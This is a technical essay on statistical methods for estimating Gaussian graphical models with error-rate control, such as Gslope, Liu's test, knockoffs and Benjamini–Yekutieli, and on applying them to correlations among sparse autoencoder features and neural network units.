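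Despite the name of its weights, Gslope requires Hochberg's condition. Its penalty shares one set of weights among all pairs, so the second or hundredth correlation can matter if it is too large for its rank, even when the first is not. Riccobello and colleagues note that many common distributions meet the condition, but they assume without proof that the sample correlations do. Anyone who does not want to assume the condition can use the Bonferroni weight with little loss, because the two sequences are nearly the same at most ranks.

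### The proof, and a gap in it

The proof works with the estimated covariance matrix W, the inverse of the estimated Θ. If the variables are sorted by true component, W is block-diagonal exactly when the estimated Θ is, so it is enough to show that W has zeros between the components.

For the graphical lasso, W solves the dual problem, which maximises log det W over positive definite matrices that have the same diagonal as S and satisfy |W_ij − S_ij| ≤ λ for every pair. Suppose every sample correlation between different components is at most λ in absolute value. Then replacing the between-component entries of any allowed W with zeros gives another allowed matrix. By Fischer's inequality, the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks, so this replacement can't lower the determinant. The solution is therefore block-diagonal.

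The argument fails only if the sample correlation between two variables in different components exceeds c(α/m). This happens with probability α/m for each such pair, and there are at most m pairs, so by the union bound the probability of failure is at most α. The bound holds however the tests depend on one another.

The graphical lasso's dual limits each difference |W_ij − S_ij| separately, whereas Gslope's limits them jointly. For every k, the k largest differences may add up to at most λ_1 + … + λ_k. Riccobello and colleagues observe that the matrix equal to S inside the components and zero between them satisfies these constraints if the k-th largest correlation between components is at most λ_k for every k. From this they conclude that the solution is block-diagonal, as it was for the graphical lasso.

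This last step does not follow, because showing that some block-diagonal matrix is allowed does not show that the best matrix is block-diagonal. Making a between-component entry nonzero may free part of the shared allowance, and using that part for a pair inside a component can increase the determinant.

The earlier thresholding example, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, is a counterexample. Its sample correlations were 0.9 for A–B, 0.25 for B–C and 0 for A–C. If A and B form one true component and C another, the condition holds because 0.25 and 0 are below the first two weights. Setting W_BC to 0 uses 0.25 of the 0.5 available to the two largest differences. This leaves 0.25 for A–B, so W_AB can fall from 0.9 only to 0.65, and the determinant is at most 0.58. If W_BC is 0.05 instead, W_AB can fall to 0.6, and with W_AC = 0.03 the determinant rises to 0.64. Gslope joins C to A and B because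 this determinant is larger.

The theorem itself survives with the same weights. The repair is to use the finer thresholding rule from the previous section, which leaves only the last weights for the pairs between components. With w pairs inside true components and m_0 = m − w between them, the rule requires that

the k-th largest |S_ij| between components is at most λ_{w+k}, for k = 1, …, m_0

Now solve the Gslope problem for block-diagonal matrices only, with the weights λ_1, …, λ_w on the pairs inside the components, and let W be the inverse of the solution. We need to check that W is allowed in the full dual. Take any a pairs inside components and any b pairs between them. Their differences from S add up to at most

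(λ_1 + … + λ_a) + (λ_{w+1} + … + λ_{w+b}) ≤ λ_1 + … + λ_{a+b}

The inequality holds because a is at most w and the weights never increase, so W satisfies every constraint. W is also optimal. The entries of Θ between components are zero, so the full penalty on Θ equals the penalty in the smaller problem, and the original objective and its dual have the same value. The Gslope solution is unique, so it must be this block-diagonal one.

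With the Holm weights, λ_{w+k} = c(α/(m + 1 − w − k)) = c(α/(m_0 + 1 − k)), which are exactly Hochberg's cutoffs for m_0 tests at level α. For the two chains, six of the 15 pairs lie inside a component and nine lie between components, so the strongest of those nine is compared with the seventh weight, c(α/9). The condition above fails only if Hochberg's procedure, applied to the pairs between components alone, rejects at least one hypothesis. All of those hypotheses are true, so under the dependence assumption the probability of a rejection is at most α. If the missing factor of one half is not restored, the same argument gives only a bound of 2α.

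### Distant false discovery rate

The Benjamini–Hochberg weights are meant for a more permissive goal, controlling the FDR. Bogdan, van den Berg and colleagues proved in *Statistical estimation and testing via the sorted L1 norm* (2013) that SLOPE with these weights controls the FDR in regression with orthogonal predictors. *SLOPE* (2014) gives the bound as q·p_0/p, where q is the chosen level and p_0 of the p coefficients are truly zero. For non-orthogonal predictors, the 2013 paper proposed adjusted weights and reported reasonable control in simulations as long as few coefficients were nonzero.

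For graphs, Riccobello and colleagues aim to control the distant FDR,

dFDR = E[V_d / max(R, 1)]

where R is the number of edges in the estimate and V_d is the number of those that join two different true components. For the two chains, adding C–D to the four true edges gives a distant share of 1/5, while adding A–C instead gives zero.

False edges inside components can make the measure look better, because they count in R but not in V_d. An estimate with the four true edges plus the false edges A–C, D–F and C–D has a distant share of 1/7, although 3/7 of its edges are false.

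Riccobello and colleagues tested the weights on block-diagonal correlation matrices at α = 0.1, with 100, 200, 400 and 800 samples and several strengths of correlation inside the blocks. The distant FDR stayed at or below α, and Gslope found many more true edges with these weights than with the Holm weights, and many more than the graphical lasso found. Tslope's distant FDR also stayed within the chosen levels on data from a t distribution, in tests with 250 samples of 50, 100 or 150 variables and levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively.

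Simulations support this control, but there is no general proof. Riccobello and colleagues expect it to hold as the sample grows, by analogy with results for regression, and leave a proof to future work. Four years later, Hejný and colleagues say only that the sequence "targets" an FDR of 10% for block-diagonal matrices when α = 0.1. Their theorem describes the distribution of the estimation error but does not bound the distant FDR.

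The repaired proof does give a bound when there are no true edges. In that case, w is zero and the Benjamini–Hochberg weights are the cutoffs of the Benjamini–Hochberg test. Under the same kind of dependence assumption, that test rejects at least one hypothesis with probability at most α, so Gslope returns an empty graph with probability at least 1 − α. When many pairs lie inside components, the weights left for the other pairs are much smaller and the argument gives no useful bound.

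We also learn little from the simulations about false edges inside components. If every pair within a block has the same nonzero correlation, as the description suggests, then every such pair is also a true edge. All possible false edges are then distant, so the distant FDR equals the ordinary FDR. A chain-structured component would be a harder test.

Even perfect control of the distant FDR would not prevent false edges from joining separate components. If 20 of an estimate's 200 edges are distant, their share is only 0.1, but they can join 21 components into one. Someone who wants to interpret the components should use the Holm or Bonferroni weights. The Benjamini–Hochberg weights are better suited to listing candidate edges for further tests.

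Rescaled weights also lose their meaning as error rates. Hejný and colleagues rescaled them in their simulation with 300 variables and noted that FDR control was not the aim there. Similarly, if one tunes the overall penalty by cross-validation and keeps only the shape of the sequence, the level α in the formula no longer describes the false edges in the result.

Riccobello and colleagues write that it would be "rather difficult (or impossible)" to construct weights that control the FDR within components. Fixed cutoffs cannot easily control it because the correlation between two variables without an edge depends on all the paths that connect them. Other methods, such as the separate regressions in *Structure Learning of Gaussian Markov Random Fields with False Discovery Rate Control* (2019), test each edge given the remaining variables.

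### When everything is connected

The component theorem is useful only if the true graph has several components. If it has just one, C_i contains every variable, so Ĉ_i ⊆ C_i holds for any estimate, including one with all possible edges. The distant FDR is zero for the same reason, so neither guarantee provides any information about the graph.

The features of a language model probably form a single component, or nearly so. Two groups of features are separate only if every feature in one is exactly independent of every feature in the other, but a text's language, topic and format each affect many features. Some SAEs also keep a fixed number of features active on every token. If we record each feature as 1 when active and 0 otherwise, the records sum to the same number on every token. Each feature's covariances with all the others therefore sum to the negative of its variance, so a feature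 that is active on only some tokens must be correlated with at least one other.

A large graph can also be connected with a small fraction of its possible edges. A random graph with 16,384 nodes and an average of 15 edges per node has less than 0.1% of the possible edges, but it is connected with a probability above 99%. The true graph of a dictionary is not random, and well-separated groups would make it harder to connect, but a single weak edge is enough to join two groups.

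We can still get a weaker guarantee by testing whether each correlation is at most some small value δ, rather than whether it is zero. For the graphical lasso, we choose λ so that a true correlation of size δ produces a sample correlation above λ with probability at most α/m. The earlier proof then shows that if all correlations between features in different groups are at most δ, the groups stay separate with probability at least 1 − α. With 16,384 features, a million independent Gaussian samples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, λ is about 0.056. The resulting components then represent groups with no correlation stronger than 0.05 between them, rather than independent groups.

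### A million tokens

The ordinary weights in the same example are small. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134,209,536 pairs, so the level for the largest weight is 0.1/134,209,536, or about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The corresponding quantile is about 6.16, and dividing it by the square root of a million gives a largest weight of about 0.0062. The smallest weight, for a single test at level 0.1, is about 0.0016.

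A correlation of 0.0062 means one feature linearly explains about 0.004% of the other's variance. With this much data, almost any real correlation is large enough to pass the test. If the samples were independent and Gaussian, sampling noise would be a fairly small problem, even with 134 million pairs. The larger problems would be that real but tiny correlations fill the graph with edges, and that pairs such as A and C get edges because they are connected through other features.

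The weights shrink further with more tokens, in proportion to 1/√n. A hundred million tokens would bring the largest weight down to about 0.0006. A researcher with that much data therefore has to choose how strong a dependence must be to matter, because a significance test does not set that threshold. One option is a fixed minimum strength, such as the value δ above.

### Tokens from the same document

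These calculations assume a million independent samples, but tokens from one document are not independent. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) points out that most work on SAEs treats them as independent anyway. The paper distinguishes features that follow a text's meaning from features that follow its syntax. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should be active only on words such as "plants".

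Persistence of this kind does not create a true correlation between two unrelated features. It makes their sample correlation noisier. Suppose each document supplies T tokens, and let c_x be the correlation between the activations of feature x on two different tokens of the same document, with c_y defined likewise for feature y. If the two features are independent of each other, the variance of their sample correlation is about

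(1/n) × [1 + (T − 1) c_x c_y]

where n is the total number of tokens. The product matters because chance agreement in one document repeats itself only if both features persist. If either feature varies independently from token to token, its c is zero and the usual formula holds.

For a million tokens from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with c_x and c_y both 0.1, the term in brackets is about 11, so the tokens give only as much information about this correlation as 91,000 independent ones. The standard deviation of the sample correlation rises from 0.001 to 0.0033. The largest weight, 0.0062, is now less than two standard deviations from zero, and a pair of unrelated features exceeds it about 6% of the time. If all 134 million pairs were like this, about 8.5 million would pass a cutoff meant to have only a 10% chance of letting any through.

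In the extreme case, features are constant within each document. The effective number of samples is then the number of documents, 1,000, and the correct largest weight is about 0.19, roughly thirty times 0.0062. So sampling noise can again be a serious problem for features that follow the topic of a text, even with a million tokens.

How much this matters depends on the dictionary. In one example text made of three passages, Bhalla and colleagues found that the features of an existing type of SAE changed on almost every token, so such features may have fairly small values of c. Their own SAEs are trained with an extra term that encourages some features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. Those features captured meaning and context better, but the persistence that makes them useful also reduces the effective number of samples.

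Comparing the graphs from two halves of the data is a common check, but it can miss false edges if the tokens are split at random. Both halves then contain tokens from the same documents, so a chance correlation between persistent features will appear in both. Each document has to go entirely into one half.

The simplest remedy is to use one random token from each document. The samples are then independent if the documents are, which requires removing near-duplicates. Collecting a million documents may be feasible, but the model has to process all the text before each chosen token. If that token is on average the 500th, a million samples require processing about 500 million tokens.

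One can also keep every token and use a smaller n in the weight formulas. The effective sample size differs between pairs, but Gslope assigns weights by rank, not by pair. A safe choice is therefore the smallest effective size of any pair, which is too strict for most of the others.

A third remedy is to estimate the cutoff from the data. The documents are cut into excerpts of equal length, and the excerpts are shuffled separately for each feature, keeping the tokens inside them in order. This removes the dependence between features but keeps each feature's persistence within an excerpt. Each shuffle gives one value, the largest absolute correlation between any two features. For α = 0.1, the 90th percentile of these values over a few hundred shuffles can replace the Bonferroni weight.

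The excerpts need to be long enough to contain most of the persistence, ideally one per document. Each repetition means recomputing all 134 million correlations. Features that depend on a token's position in the excerpt would stay correlated after the shuffle, making the cutoff too high unless the excerpts' starting points also vary. But the method needs no formula for the persistence and doesn't assume that activations are Gaussian.

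## Controlling false edges inside a connected component

Mapping direct dependence requires controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) over all pairs, including pairs inside one component, such as A and C in the chain A–B–C. Methods designed for this test each pair's partial correlation instead of its ordinary correlation.

### More samples than variables

If there are more samples than variables, S normally has an inverse, which gives a sample partial correlation r for every pair. If the samples are independent and Gaussian and the pair has no edge, r√((n − p)/(1 − r²)) follows Student's t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. This distribution is exact however strongly other variables connect the two, and it gives a p-value for every pair.

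Because these tests depend on one another, *GGM knockoff filter* (Li and Maathuis, 2019) points to the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which controls the FDR under any dependence. It is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the level divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of pairs. For 16,384 features, the divisor is about 19.3. With a million independent samples, this raises the strictest cutoff for a partial correlation only slightly, from 0.0062 to 0.0067.

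This method also requires much less computation than Gslope because it uses one matrix inversion instead of many eigendecompositions. For 131,072 features, the inversion takes about 2p³ operations and would finish in under ten minutes on the hardware that needs 26 days for a thousand iterations of Gslope.

However, the samples have to be independent. With features that stay constant within each of 1,000 documents, S has no inverse for 16,384 features.

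### Liu's test

Liu (2013), in *Gaussian Graphical Model Estimation with False Discovery Rate Control*, constructed a test that also works with fewer samples than variables. It starts with nodewise regression, which predicts each variable from all the others. Write e_i for the errors that remain in x_i, and b_ij for the coefficient of x_j in the prediction of x_i. With the true coefficients,

b_ij = −Θ_ij / Θ_ii,  Cov(e_i, e_j) = Θ_ij / (Θ_ii Θ_jj)

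so two variables have an edge exactly when their errors are correlated. For A and B in the chain, the covariance of the errors is −0.28. It is negative although the partial correlation is positive, because each of the two regressions includes the other variable as a predictor.

With few samples, one has to estimate the coefficients by a penalised method such as the lasso, which shrinks them. If the regression for x_j gives x_i a coefficient that is too small by δ, the errors e_j still contain δx_i, which creates a false covariance with e_i. Liu's statistic adds two terms that cancel this bias:

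T_ij = (1/n) Σ_k (e_ki e_kj + e_ki² b_ji + e_kj² b_ij),  T̂_ij = T_ij √(n / (r_ii r_jj))

Here k runs over the samples and r_ii is the mean of the squared errors e_ki². The shrinkage raises the first term by about δr_ii and lowers the second by the same amount. For a pair without an edge, T̂ is approximately standard normal. For a pair with an edge, it is centred near √n times the partial correlation. This product is 5.1 for A and B with 100 samples.

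The test then applies one cutoff t to all pairs. If none of the m pairs had an edge, about 2m(1 − Φ(t)) would pass by chance, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Liu takes the smallest t up to 2√(log p) at which this number is at most α times the number of pairs that actually pass. With 100 variables, for example, about 13 of the 4,950 pairs would pass a cutoff of 3 by chance. If 200 pairs pass, the estimated share of false edges is 0.067. This is acceptable at α = 0.1, and a lower cutoff may also work.

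Liu proves that as n and p grow, the FDR approaches α times the share of pairs that have no edge. The actual share of false edges in the estimate approaches the same value. The theorem has these conditions:

- The data are Gaussian, the variances and the diagonal entries of Θ stay bounded, and p grows no faster than some power of n.
- At least a fixed share of all pairs have no edge.
- At least √(log log p) pairs have a partial correlation of 4√(log p / n) or more in absolute value.
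- The number of entries above (log p)^(−2−γ) in any row of Θ grows no faster than p^ρ, for some γ > 0 and ρ < 1/2.
- The regressions are accurate enough. For the lasso, it suffices that every variable has far fewer neighbours than λ_min √n / (log p)^(3/2), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

For 16,384 features and a million samples, the third condition is easy to meet, since it requires only two edges with partial correlations above about 0.012. The last is harder to meet. √n / (log p)^(3/2) is about 33, and λ_min is at most 1 for standardised variables, so a feature with dozens of neighbours may be a problem for the lasso. The theorem is asymptotic and gives no exact maximum, but it suggests that features connected to much of the dictionary would cause problems. With a million independent samples, ordinary regression avoids this condition.

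In simulations with 100 samples and 50 to 400 variables, the lasso version of Liu's test had an FDR between 0.07 and 0.12 at a target of 0.1. With 400 variables, it found 75% of the edges in a band graph, where each variable is joined to the two nearest variables on each side. It found 93% in a graph of small hubs but only 16% in a random graph, whose partial correlations were all below 0.26.

The graphical lasso did much worse when cross-validation chose its penalty, with an FDR between 0.83 and 0.95. With 200 variables, no penalty kept the FDR at or below 0.2 while finding more than 5% of the edges in the band or random graph. The band graph is a single component with many absent edges, so it tests control of false edges within a component, which Gslope's block-diagonal simulations leave out.

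### Nodewise SLOPE

One can also put the sorted penalty into the separate regressions. In *Structure Learning of Gaussian Markov Random Fields with False Discovery Rate Control*, Lee, Sobczyk and Bogdan choose the coefficients β of each variable x_i to minimise

½‖x_i − X_{−i}β‖² + σ̂_i Σ_k λ_k |β|_(k),  λ_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − kq / (2(p − 1)))

where X_{−i} contains all the other variables, σ̂_i is the estimated standard deviation of the errors, and q is the target FDR. These are Benjamini–Hochberg weights for p − 1 tests. The algorithm converts each set of coefficients into a column of Θ and then averages the two estimates of each entry. An edge therefore normally survives if either regression selects it.

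One recommendation for predictors that are not orthogonal is to raise the later weights to allow for errors in the coefficients already selected. If a weight would rise above the one before it, that weight and all later ones are set to the earlier value. This can remove most of the variation in the weights. With 500 variables, q = 0.05 and 100 samples, the first weight is 3.89 and the second would be 4.00, so every weight becomes 3.89 and the penalty is an ordinary lasso. Even with 400 samples, the weights only fall from 3.89 to 3.72.

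Their FDR theorem uses the unadjusted weights and applies only when the predictors form groups that are orthogonal to one another, and those within a group are so similar that SLOPE gives them equal coefficients. With 500 variables scaled to length 1 and q = 0.05, correlations within each group must be above about 0.9999996, so the predictors in a group are almost exact copies of one another.

It also controls the FDR only within each variable's estimated neighbourhood. Li and Maathuis show that the FDR of the whole graph may still be high. Suppose p variables have no edges between them, and a procedure arranges them in a ring and reports one random edge of the ring. Each variable has a false neighbour with probability 2/p, so with 1,000 variables the FDR in each neighbourhood is 0.002. But the reported graph always consists of one false edge, so the FDR of the graph is 1.

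In simulations with 500 variables and 100 to 400 samples, nodewise SLOPE had an FDR over the whole graph close to the target of 0.05, and it found considerably more true edges than a graphical lasso set to control the family-wise error rate. But the true graph consisted of 125 separate blocks of four variables, with an edge between every pair in a block, so every possible false edge joined two components. These simulations therefore do not test control of false edges inside a component either.

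### Knockoff copies

Li and Maathuis do prove that their method controls false edges over the whole graph. In the regression for x_i, the method gives every other variable x_j an artificial copy x̃_j, called a knockoff, to compete with it. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, and x̃_j has the same correlation with every other original as x_j does. Only the correlation between x_j and its own copy is lower, so that the regression can distinguish them. The construction does not use x_i, so the copies add no information about it beyond what the originals contain.

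The method then regresses x_i on the originals and copies together, gradually lowering the penalty. One possible score, W_j, is the penalty at which x_j enters the model minus the penalty at which its copy enters. If x_j has an edge to x_i, it should usually enter before its copy and get a positive score. If it has no edge, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so a nonzero score is equally likely to be positive or negative.

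The negative scores therefore show roughly how many positive ones arose by chance. For a single regression, the knockoff method selects the variables with W_j ≥ T, where T is the smallest threshold at which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −T) / (number of scores ≥ T) ≤ q

For example, 20 scores above T and one below −T give an estimated share of 2/20, or 0.1.

A graph needs p such regressions, and their scores depend on one another. Running each one at level q/p would control the FDR of the whole graph, but it would never select anything, because the ratio above is always greater than 1/p. Li and Maathuis instead compare the negative scores in each regression with the number of edges in the whole graph. In one version, which keeps an edge only if both regressions select it, the thresholds T_i must satisfy

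(a + number of scores ≤ −T_i in regression i) / (number of edges) ≤ 2q / (c_a p)  for every i

with a = 1 and c_a = 1.93, or a = 0.01 and c_a = 102. Among the thresholds that satisfy this, the method takes those that give the most edges. The FDR over all edges is then at most q for independent Gaussian data with n ≥ 2p, without any condition on how sparse the graph is and without letting n go to infinity.

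The drawback is that the method cannot find very sparse graphs. Even with no negative scores, the condition requires an average of at least ac_a/q neighbours per variable, which is about 10 for q = 0.1. For the two chains A–B–C and D–E–F, this means at least 31 edges, but six variables form only 15 pairs, so the method always returns an empty graph. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, a non-empty estimate would need at least 83,600 edges.

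The user must also make many choices, including how to score the variables. Li and Maathuis considered 880 combinations of these choices and found that some worked well on one graph but detected no edges on another. Trying them all and keeping the largest graph would lose the guarantee. Instead, they use half of the data to choose a combination and then reuse that half in a restricted way, which preserves the guarantee but requires n ≥ 4p.

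They tested this version on 200 variables with 1,500 to 4,000 samples. It controlled the FDR in every setting, as did the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, while Liu's test exceeded the target FDR on band graphs with weak edges. The knockoff filter sometimes found more than three times as many true edges as Benjamini–Yekutieli, but in some cases it found no edges when samples were few, edges were weak or the target FDR was strict.

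The choice of method greatly affected the graph estimated from expression data for 50 genes, even at the same nominal FDR of 0.2. Benjamini–Yekutieli found 252 edges, the knockoff filter 425 and the lasso version of Liu's test 518. A version of Liu's test that used a different regression method reported all 1,225 possible edges.

### Newer methods

*False Discovery Rate Control for Gaussian Graphical Models via Neighborhood Screening* (Koka, Machkour and Muma, 2024) replaces knockoffs with random dummy variables, which don't have to match the correlations of the real ones. In each regression, the method adds p − 1 dummies to the real predictors, selects variables one at a time and stops as soon as it selects a dummy. It repeats this with new dummies and keeps the predictors selected in more than half of the runs.

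On average, each of the p regressions, one per feature, should select at most one false neighbour, so together they should select at most p. The method reports an estimated FDR of p/R rather than letting the user choose the rate. Here R is the number of selections, and an edge found from both ends counts twice. With 16,384 features and 200,000 selections, the estimate would be 0.08.

The proof that the FDR is at most p/R has a gap, because it treats R as fixed although R varies from sample to sample. A bound on the average number of false selections does not bound the average fraction of selections that are false. Suppose a procedure makes 2p false selections and no true ones in half of all samples, and 100p true selections and no false ones in the other half. It makes p false selections on average, which satisfies the bound used in the proof, but its FDR is 0.5, while p/R averages 0.255.

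In the simulations of Koka and colleagues, with 100 variables and 400 to 1,200 samples, the FDR stayed below the estimate. The method also found more true edges than Benjamini–Hochberg and two knockoff methods on all three types of graph, especially with fewer samples. It may scale better than knockoffs, because the computation for one selection problem grows only in proportion to n times p.

Sogan, Rebafka and Villers (2026), in *A Bayesian framework with adaptive elastic nets*, try to gain power by learning the shape of the graph. Their model assigns each variable to a hidden group, and the probability ω of an edge depends on the groups of the two variables. An entry of Θ comes from a narrow distribution g around zero if there is no edge, and from a wider normal distribution φ if there is one. Given the groups, the probability that a pair has no edge is

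(1 − ω) g(Θ_ij) / [(1 − ω) g(Θ_ij) + ω φ(Θ_ij)]

The algorithm alternates between estimating the groups and estimating Θ, with a stronger L1 penalty on less likely edges. It then converts the edge probabilities into an estimated FDR for each possible cutoff. A moderately large entry can therefore count as an edge between two groups that are densely connected to each other, but not between two that are sparsely connected.

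With 100 variables and 100 samples, the new method kept the share of false edges below the target of 0.1 on all four types of graph tested. Liu's test occasionally exceeded the target on graphs with hubs. The new method also found the most edges on graphs with hubs or groups. But Sogan and colleagues' theorem bounds only the error of the regression coefficients, not the FDR. The formula also uses the estimated Θ_ij as if it were the true value, so an uncertain estimate counts as much as a precise one of the same size.

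### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it controls | Main conditions | Largest test described | Edges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gslope | Family-wise error rate between components (Holm weights); distant FDR in simulations only | Gaussian data; suitable dependence between tests | 300 variables | More than the graphical lasso |
| Partial correlations with Benjamini–Yekutieli | FDR over all pairs | Gaussian data; n > p | 200 variables | Often few |
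| Liu's test | FDR over all pairs, as n and p grow | Gaussian data; few neighbours per variable | 400 variables | 16% to 93% at 400 variables |
| Nodewise SLOPE | FDR in each neighbourhood | Gaussian errors; predictors orthogonal or nearly identical | 500 variables | More than the graphical lasso |
| Knockoff filter | FDR over all pairs | Gaussian data; n ≥ 2p; useful only if the graph is dense enough | 200 variables | Many or none |
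| Dummy variables | FDR in simulations; proof has a gap | Gaussian data | 100 variables | More than Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Bayesian groups | FDR in simulations only | Gaussian data; edges roughly follow groups | 100 variables | Most on graphs with hubs or groups |

The percentages and rankings come from different simulations, so they cannot be used to rank the methods against one another. None of these tests of partial correlation was compared with Gslope.

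Partial correlations with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure seem the best starting point when there are far more independent samples than features. The guarantee is exact, the method needs no tuning, and the low power seen with a few thousand samples matters much less with a million. Liu's test is the natural alternative when independent samples are scarce, provided no feature has too many neighbours. Gslope is still useful for estimating the values in Θ and for separating components.

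At a million samples, each of these tests also needs a minimum edge strength, as Gslope does.

### The model behind the tests

All of these methods rely on a Gaussian model. In Liu's test, for example, the errors of a pair without an edge are uncorrelated. If they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent, which is why T̂ has variance 1. Errors that are not jointly Gaussian can be uncorrelated and still tend to be large on the same tokens. If this makes the average of e_i²e_j² four times what it would be under independence, the standard deviation of T̂ doubles, and a cutoff meant to let through 5% of pairs without an edge lets through about 33%.

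Researchers often try to make their data fit the model. Li and Maathuis transformed their gene data so that each variable looked approximately normal, and Sogan and colleagues did the same with their stock returns. Transforming each variable separately does not ensure that the variables are jointly Gaussian.

*Estimating Undirected Graphs* gives bootstrap confidence intervals for partial correlations when there are fewer variables than samples. The bootstrap estimates how much a result varies by resampling the data, so it can replace the Gaussian variance formula. But the edges still represent only linear dependence.

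Suppose B is standard normal, and A and C are each B² plus independent noise of variance 1. A and C are independent given B, so the conditional-independence graph is the chain A–B–C. But B is uncorrelated with B², so a linear regression on B explains none of the variation in A or C. The partial correlation between A and C is therefore 0.67, while B has a partial correlation of zero with both. With enough data, a test of partial correlations would detect the edge A–C but miss A–B and B–C. Its FDR would still count as zero, because the A–C entry of Θ is nonzero.

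*The Wreaths of KHAN* (2024) controls the FDR for features of a graph whenever the estimated edge weights are approximately normal in large samples, and it shows that this holds for the Ising model as well as the Gaussian one. The Ising model describes variables with two states, so it could apply to records of whether each SAE feature is active. But those records would omit how strongly a feature is active, and the model allows variables to interact only in pairs.

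## What an edge can mean inside a network

Suppose we know Σ exactly, so there is no sampling error and every edge marks a nonzero entry of the true Θ. What we can infer from an edge about the computation depends on where its two units are and on the data we ran through the network.

### Neurons in the same layer

Neurons in the same layer of a feedforward network are not connected to each other, so an edge between two of them reflects their shared inputs and the choice of data.

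A researcher could change or remove the edge between two neurons by choosing different inputs, even with the same weights. For example, suppose two neurons have values h₁ = z₁ + z₂ and h₂ = z₁ − z₂ before the nonlinearity, where the inputs z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and have variances v₁ and v₂. The correlation between the neurons is then (v₁ − v₂)/(v₁ + v₂). It is 0.5 when the variances are 3 and 1, and −0.5 when they are 1 and 3. When the variances are equal, the correlation is zero and there is no edge.

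SAE features are a partial exception. If an SAE keeps only the 80 strongest features on each token, one feature can push another out. But this competition happens inside the SAE, and the language model would run the same way without it.

### Connections across layers

Edges between layers can correspond to real connections. In a linear network, we can work out exactly when they do. Write the activations as x = Bx + ε, where B_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i and ε is independent noise with variances ω_i on the diagonal of Ω. Input units have no incoming weights, so their noise is simply their activation. Solving for x gives x = (I − B)⁻¹ε, and inverting the covariance of x gives

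Θ = (I − B)ᵀ Ω⁻¹ (I − B)

For two different units i and j, this means

Θ_ij = −B_ij/ω_i − B_ji/ω_j + Σ_k B_ki B_kj / ω_k

The terms with minus signs come from a direct connection between i and j. The sum runs over every unit k that takes input from both. An edge therefore requires a direct connection or a shared target. *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation* (Loh and Bühlmann, 2013) proved this without assuming Gaussian noise.

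The smallest example of a shared target is the sum from the discussion of screening, B = A + C + noise, where A, C and the noise are independent and each has variance 1. Here B is a unit, not the weight matrix.

| | Σ: A | Σ: B | Σ: C | Θ: A | Θ: B | Θ: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A and C are independent and neither affects the other, yet their partial correlation is −1/√(2 × 2), or −1/2. If we know that B is 3, A and C should add up to roughly 3, so a high value of A makes a high value of C less likely. Recording B therefore creates a false edge between A and C, whereas in the chain A–B–C it removes one. The minus sign also doesn't indicate that A and C inhibit each other, since the partial correlation would be +1/2 if B were A − C + noise.

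One shared target has little effect on the partial correlation between its inputs if their weights are small, but the effects of a whole layer of shared targets can add up. Suppose 100 independent inputs of variance 1 feed 100 units, each weight is randomly 0.1 or −0.1, and the noise has variance 1. Every direct connection then has a partial correlation of about 0.07 in absolute value. Any two inputs share all 100 targets, and the partial correlation between them is typically about 0.05 in absolute value. For about 13% of the 4,950 input pairs, it is stronger than the partial correlation of any direct connection.

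A direct connection can also be missing from the graph. If B = 0.5A + noise and C = A + 0.5B + noise, with all noise variances 1, the direct connection contributes −0.5 to the A–B entry and the shared target C contributes +0.5. The entry is therefore zero, and the graph has no edge between A and B even though A feeds B. Loh and Bühlmann assume that such cancellations do not occur, and an exact cancellation has probability zero if the weights are drawn independently from continuous distributions. But training does not draw weights independently, and even a near-cancellation can push an edge below the minimum strength a researcher has set.

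In a strictly layered network, edges that come from shared targets are easy to discard. All the inputs of a unit lie in the layer just before it, so two units with a shared target are always in the same layer, and an edge between two layers can only be a direct connection. But transformers, the networks behind most language models, are not strictly layered. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which all later layers read. A later unit can therefore take input from one unit in layer 3 and another in layer 7, which can create an edge between those two units even if they have no connection.

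A more general solution is to regress each unit only on the units before it, which requires knowing their order. Loh and Bühlmann mention this option but consider it unrealistic in most applications, because the order is rarely known. In a neural network, the layers give this order. Regressing B on A and C gives the correct weights of 1 and 1, and regressing C on A gives zero. Gslope cannot use the order because it estimates a single symmetric matrix over all the units.

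### Networks without noise

The formula for Θ divides by the noise variances, but a trained network normally has no noise, so the same input always produces the same activations. If B = A + C exactly, B − A − C has zero variance, so Σ is singular and Θ does not exist. If we add noise with variance ω to B, the partial correlation between A and C is −1/(1 + ω). This is −0.5 for ω = 1 and −0.99 for ω = 0.01, so reducing the noise strengthens the false edge.

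A nonlinearity such as the ReLU can keep Σ from being exactly singular, because no linear formula reproduces its output exactly. How much this helps depends on how often the ReLU outputs zero. Suppose the activations in the previous layer are jointly Gaussian. If the weighted sum entering the ReLU has mean zero, those activations linearly explain 73% of the variance of its output. If the mean is two standard deviations above zero, they explain 99.5%, and Σ is nearly singular. The unexplained part takes the place of the noise, but it still depends on the inputs, and the unexplained parts of two units can be correlated. This can add edges that the linear formula does not predict.

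Σ can be singular even when all the recorded activations come from a single layer. If a layer computes 4,000 weighted sums of 1,000 activations, those sums vary in at most 1,000 independent directions before the nonlinearity. Collecting more inputs would not help, because the true Σ is singular, not just the sample estimate.

The residual stream worsens the problem by carrying near-copies from layer to layer. Suppose x is a value in the stream with variance 1, and the next layer adds an independent update with variance 0.01, giving x′. A unit y reads the original value as y = x + noise, with noise variance 1. If we record only x and y, their partial correlation is 0.71. If we also record x′, it falls to 0.10, because x′ predicts y almost as well as x does. With an update variance of 0.0001, it falls to 0.01. The connection from x to y is the same in every case, but once x′ is recorded, a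 threshold on edge strength could easily remove the edge between them.

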